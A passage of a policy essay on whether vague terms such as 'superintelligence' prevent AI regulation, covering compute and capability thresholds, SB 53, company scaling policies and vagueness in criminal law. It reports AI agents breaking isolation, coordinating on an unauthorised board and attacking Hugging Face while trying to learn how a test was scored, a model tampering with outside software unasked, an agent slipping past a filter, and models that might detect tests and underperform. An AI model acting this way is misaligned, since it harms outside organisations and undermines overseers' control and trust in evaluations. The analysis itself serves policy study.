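| Is the mechanism modelled? | Yes, and tested against data | The spread of disease is, public behaviour less well | A few models, none tested against a takeover |
| Is there a record of past events? | Yes for warming so far, none for modern societies at much higher temperatures | Yes, centuries of epidemics | None of a takeover, some of smaller incidents |
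| Is there an agreed trigger for action? | A temperature goal without an official test | A legal definition that needs judgment | No international one |

Definitions explain little of the difference between the columns. Governments acted on climate change without defining "dangerous", and health officials acted in 2009 without an agreed meaning for "pandemic". Anyone who refuses to consider a warning about AI until its terms are exactly defined is asking for more precision than either of those warnings had.

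Cowen is right that the fields differ in their measurements, models and records, but he is a little generous to the other two. A standard epidemic model sorts people into those who can catch a disease, those who have caught it and those who have recovered, and calculates how quickly they move from one group to the next. It doesn't predict whether people will obey an order to stay at home. No one has a tested equation for whether a government will start a nuclear war, and ministers who prepare for one rely on war games and expert opinion. Much of an AI catastrophe would depend on choices by companies, governments and the machines themselves, so it would be unfair to expect all of it to be modelled as well as the warming effect of carbon dioxide.

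### What the vague word describes

The best reason for treating AI differently is that its vague word, "superintelligence", often names the hazard itself. The vague word in the climate treaty, "dangerous", judges a quantity that scientists measure, so people who disagree about what is dangerous can still use the same measurements. If we delete "superintelligence" from "superintelligence could kill everyone", the claim becomes "something could kill everyone", and nobody can look for that or measure how fast it is approaching.

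Pandemic planning weakens this argument but doesn't refute it. A health ministry that stockpiles masks for the next new virus is preparing for a hazard that nobody has seen and that may not exist yet. It can do so because viruses are familiar and past ones show roughly how the next will behave, whereas a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything would be an unfamiliar kind of thing.

People who warn about AI can answer by describing the hazard without the disputed term, as AI systems that work for long periods without supervision, can break into computers, and use means their operators have forbidden. Researchers measured all three in 2026.

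METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's *50 percent time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system has a 50 percent chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated this at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It later cut its figures for recent systems by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

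METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because it has too few tasks of that length. Its scale therefore stops being reliable well below superintelligence, just as Wedgwood's clay stopped being a reliable measure of temperature in the hottest kilns. The scale also credits a system with tasks of a given length when it fails half of them, and completing long software projects is different from taking over a country.

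The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI systems can attack computers. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that, before OpenAI released its newest model, the institute tested it in a simulation with the filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model tampered with software that other organisations depended on, although nobody had asked it to and those targets were outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

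A real attack had already taken place in July, when a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, another OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot.

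These findings show what AI systems can do now and how some of them misbehave, but they are not evidence of an attempt to kill or rule anyone. METR concluded that the agents in July seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI contained them, which is evidence against the idea that such systems are already beyond control, though its slowness in tracing the attack is weak evidence for it.

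They do partly support the reply about the vague word. People could check the prediction that "AI agents will break into an outside company's computers without permission", and it came true. No measurement yet supports the harder part of the warning, that more capable systems will do this on a scale nobody can stop. To infer that from the first prediction, we need to know how the rate of misbehaviour changes as abilities grow and whether people's ability to contain it keeps up. The institute's two percentages are the right sort of evidence, but they cover only two models, which is too few to show a trend.

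Events in 2026 have also weakened some of El Louadi's case. He wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, independent strategic behaviour, or misalignment that was lethal and impossible to fix. The agents' conduct in July makes the claim about strategic behaviour doubtful. As for self-improvement, Anthropic stated in September 2026 that its models "led" 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, although people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Nobody has yet observed lethal misalignment that is impossible to fix. El Louadi argued that sixty years without such things should make people more sceptical. But if self-improvement begins only when machines can do most AI research, we would not expect to see it during the decades when they could do very little of that research.

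### The same standard for both sides

People who want protection from AI should meet the standard that OSHA's benzene rule failed to meet in court, where evidence from high exposures was not enough to justify a rule about low ones. Someone who wants to ban systems far beyond today's is extrapolating in the opposite direction, from weak systems to strong ones, and has to explain why the evidence carries over. They should also publish the steps of their argument so that critics can examine them, as titotal did, and should not present an average of guesses as a measured rate.

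Sceptics of AI risk should say what would persuade them, as Cowen did when he named two features that a model of the risk ought to have. They should also support their own forecasts, such as that AI will do more good than harm or that restrictions will backfire. And they can't fairly demand a record of past AI takeovers, since nobody asked climate scientists for a record of industrial societies that had already been through four degrees of warming.

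The charge of a double standard is fair against critics who want an exact definition of superintelligence or an observed catastrophe before anyone acts, but not against those who want better evidence before an expensive measure, because a higher cost raises the threshold for acting on any risk. A researcher on the MTAIR project, whose method appears in the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, recommends first working out which probabilities would change the decision, and only then estimating the risk.

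Some decisions require knowing very little about the risk. A rule that laboratories must properly isolate their agents during hacking tests would have helped Hugging Face a good deal in July, whatever the chance of extinction. A worldwide halt to training more capable systems would cost vastly more, and its supporters can't justify it by the July break-in alone. They have to show that something far worse is likely enough.

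## Measurable thresholds in place of undefined terms

Legislators can restrict a danger without defining it by setting a limit on something measurable and attaching a duty to that limit. Most American states make it an offence to drive with 0.08 grams or more of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, so nobody has to settle what "drunk" means. This limit is a *proxy threshold*, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of a harm or hazard that is hard to define.

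A proxy threshold leads to two kinds of mistake. The alcohol limit catches some people who could drive safely at 0.09, and it misses some who are dangerous at 0.05. Lowering the limit would catch more of the dangerous drivers but also more of the safe ones, so the best limit depends partly on what happens to the people who are caught.

Suppose companies release 100 AI models in a year, 10 of them dangerous, and a government is choosing between two limits on some measurable property of the models.

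| | Lower limit | Higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the limit | 40 | 12 |
| Dangerous models caught | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless models caught | 31 | 6 |
| Dangerous models missed | 1 | 4 |

The lower limit catches 28 more models, three of them dangerous. Suppose developers must file a safety report for each model caught, which costs $50,000 and prevents $1 million of expected damage if the model is dangerous. The lower limit then costs an extra $1.4 million and saves another $3 million. A ban might cost $20 million per model and prevent $100 million of damage per dangerous one. Banning models above the higher limit would be worthwhile, since it would cost $240 million and save $600 million, but lowering the limit would cost another $560 million and save only $300 million more. The same government could sensibly use the lower limit for reports and the higher one for bans.

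### Training compute

The best-known proxy for dangerous AI is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word fragment in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations.

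The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The 400-billion-parameter model would be subject to the European duties but not to the Californian law.

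Models don't suddenly become dangerous at either figure. Compute is a convenient proxy because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

The AI Act allows a model's classification to be corrected in either direction, so the limit mainly determines who has to make the case. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the limit, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit as posing systemic risk if its abilities or number of users justify it.

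Compute becomes a worse proxy as engineers learn to get the same performance from less of it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14. At the central rate, that requirement falls to a tenth in about 27 months, so a model just under California's limit could then do what once took ten times as much compute. Developers can also improve a model that stays under the limit by training it on a larger model's answers or letting it work longer on each question after training. As budgets grow, more ordinary models also exceed the limit. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10²⁵ operations by June 2025. A fixed limit can therefore miss increasing numbers of dangerous models and catch more harmless ones. The Commission can amend the European figure, and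 SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

People also adjust their behaviour to stay below a limit. Many French labour rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) reports far more firms just below that size than just above it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. A French firm with 49 employees is still small, but a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and improves its model in other ways avoids the Californian duties without making the model any safer.

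### How SB 53 defines a catastrophe

SB 53 defines the harm as well as the models. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
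- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition comes closer to passing the clarity test than "catastrophe" does, but a clairvoyant who knew the death toll would still have to decide whether the model's contribution was "material". It also excludes some harms that most people would call catastrophic. If an AI system stole $1,000 from each of two million people, it would do $2 billion of damage, but the thefts might not count as a single incident. A tyranny established without mass killing might not qualify either.

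Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The vague words cause few problems for this requirement, because a developer who is unsure whether a risk is "material" can discuss it anyway.

Reporting an incident is more demanding, because the developer must recognise the event when it happens and notify the state within 15 days. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would probably not have counted on that ground.

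Federal officials may ask for earlier reports. In October 2026 President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group plans to examine whether laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. A laboratory can recognise these events more easily than a catastrophic risk, and can report them before anyone is hurt.

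### Dangerous capabilities instead of AGI

Some proposals define thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of its training compute. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend basing policy on three capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. Like Toner, they prefer specific milestones to "an unspecified threshold for AGI". They point out that a system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it couldn't fold clothes.

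They keep the word "superintelligence", which they consider much clearer than "AGI". Their definition, "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", is no more exact than the usual one. The word is still adequate for their paper because the policies they recommend depend on the three capabilities.

Naming a capability is only the first step towards a threshold, because a term like "highly sophisticated" is also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest some measures, including a trial of whether amateurs in a secure setting can use a model to create powerful biological or cyber weapons. Such a trial is a much closer measure of the feared harm than compute is, but it takes longer than counting operations, and nobody can run it until the model exists.

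Capability tests can also mislead. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model that detected a test might likewise underperform, whether or not its developer intended it to.

Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that rival powers would voluntarily stop at a threshold for hacking or autonomous operation, because their armed forces want those capabilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, an agreement based on such thresholds would need more than a good definition.

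A threshold can also trigger a milder response than a halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose specifying when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they want to begin with measures that have few downsides even if the risk never materialises. One such measure, giving governments more information about how far companies have automated their research, can start before anyone agrees on the threshold.

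### When companies applied their own thresholds

Anthropic wrote capability thresholds into its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy matched levels of capability with protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic soon found that it couldn't always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out.

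In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy* reports that the company had expected predefined thresholds to give the whole industry clear points to coordinate on, but had run into a "zone of ambiguity". AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* quotes the company as finding the thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, a summary of the new policy, reports that the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI that can automate AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence.

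Version 3.0 also dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still lists capability thresholds, but as part of its recommendations for the whole industry. Ambiguity was one reason for the change, and competition was another. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A more exact threshold would not have removed that competitive pressure.

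Some of the ambiguity comes from uncertainty about what a model can do. "Significantly help" is vague, but even if it had an exact meaning, such as doubling an amateur's chance of success, Anthropic would have needed a long experiment to find out whether a model met it. A rule can deal with both problems by stating what a company must do when it is unsure. Requiring protections whenever the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold gives it a reason to improve its tests, while requiring them only once it is sure gives it a reason to leave the question open.

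OpenAI acted on this kind of doubt in August 2026. The Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls.

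On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI would let only a small group of testers use the model's full hacking abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

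OpenAI therefore stopped some work 25 days before it was willing to say that Astra had crossed the threshold. When it did say so, it restricted access but went ahead with the release. The definition of "Critical" was the same on both dates, and the consequences depended on how OpenAI had decided to respond. OpenAI also wrote the definition, applied it to its own product and chose the response, and better wording can't fix that weakness.

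### The Statement on Superintelligence and the White House Accord

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This rough definition doesn't specify any tasks or tests, or how far AI must outperform humans.

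Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

The statement's description is clear enough for a petition, since people who sign it know roughly what they oppose, and a government could start drafting a law from it. Ball is right that the description could not serve as the law itself. A developer can't know in advance whether a training run will produce a system that outperforms all humans, and by the time tests show that it does, the developer has already broken the law. A prohibition would have to apply to some earlier step that inspectors can recognise. The conditions for lifting it would also have to be more precise, because neither "broad scientific consensus"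 nor "strong public support" has an obvious test.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence hardly depends on the word in its title. President Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed this one-page document on 29 September 2026. As The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports, the companies committed themselves to four things:

1. internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from hacking
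2. a team that checks these controls
3. an independent outside auditor
4. an independent committee of the board.

The commitments apply to "frontier models". The accord appears to define neither that phrase nor "super intelligence".

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who signed the accord, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. These gaps are more serious than the missing definition. The auditors must assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a control that is weak by design could pass.

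An executive order that Trump signed on the same day tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and it does define the new term. The text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives it the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" has in an existing statute. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that meaning as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, which would seem to include a program that recommends films.

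This definition is fairly clear, but it is useless as a warning sign because it covers almost everything the industry makes. Under it, the ban called for in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would apply even to spam filters. The renaming was meant to get rid of the word "artificial", which Trump had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

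The order also gives Trump's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition. Yeni Şafak's *Trump orders federal use of 'super intelligence' over 'AI'* reports that the definition should reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier". If the definition changes as the frontier advances, a system that counts as super intelligence this year might not count next year, though it would be just as dangerous.

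The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that the order imposes no duties on them. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, but if it does, existing laws could cover different products. The firm also warns that voluntary commitments like the accord's can acquire legal force. Customers may copy them into contracts, courts may treat them as the standard of care, and regulators may accuse a signatory that ignores them of deceiving the public. A company in any of these disputes would want to know which of its models are "frontier models".

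### Vagueness in criminal law

Courts demand the most precision when a law punishes people. Under the American Constitution, a criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that police and judges can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that imposed fines and prison on contractors who paid less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", because wages varied and the boundaries of a locality were unclear.

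The Court applied this rule to a law about risk in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal statute gave much longer sentences to people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, a category that included crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The government argued that some crimes plainly fit this description, but the Court replied that a few clear cases do not make a vague criminal law valid. This rule is stricter than the test across sharpenings, which a precaution can pass despite borderline cases.

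Criminal laws may still depend on matters of degree. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties for "undue" restraints of trade, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that people's fate often depends on judging correctly how far they may go. In *Johnson*, the Court objected to making judges imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate its risk, not to punishing someone for creating a "substantial risk" by what he actually did. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses, particularly when the penalties are civil, because a company can get legal advice or ask the regulator.

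A government can study superintelligence with a very loose definition, because the worst outcome is some wasted research money. It also doesn't need an exact definition to officially find that a danger exists, as the EPA did with greenhouse gases.

A duty to report needs a triggering event that the company can recognise when it happens. The trigger can be broad and include doubtful cases, since an unnecessary report is a small burden. But SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, and the larger the fine for missing a report, the stronger the case for listing the events exactly.

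A prohibition must let a developer find out before starting whether a project is legal. A compute limit does this directly, though like any proxy it will misclassify some projects. Legislators can also require developers to get permission first. American law forbids companies to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has found it safe and effective. "Safe" is vague, but the company learns the agency's decision before it sells anything. A law could similarly forbid training runs above a certain size without a licence, and let a regulator judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate.

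That arrangement would also make punishment possible. Prosecutors would only have to prove that the developer had exceeded the limit without a licence, not that anyone had tried to build a superintelligence.
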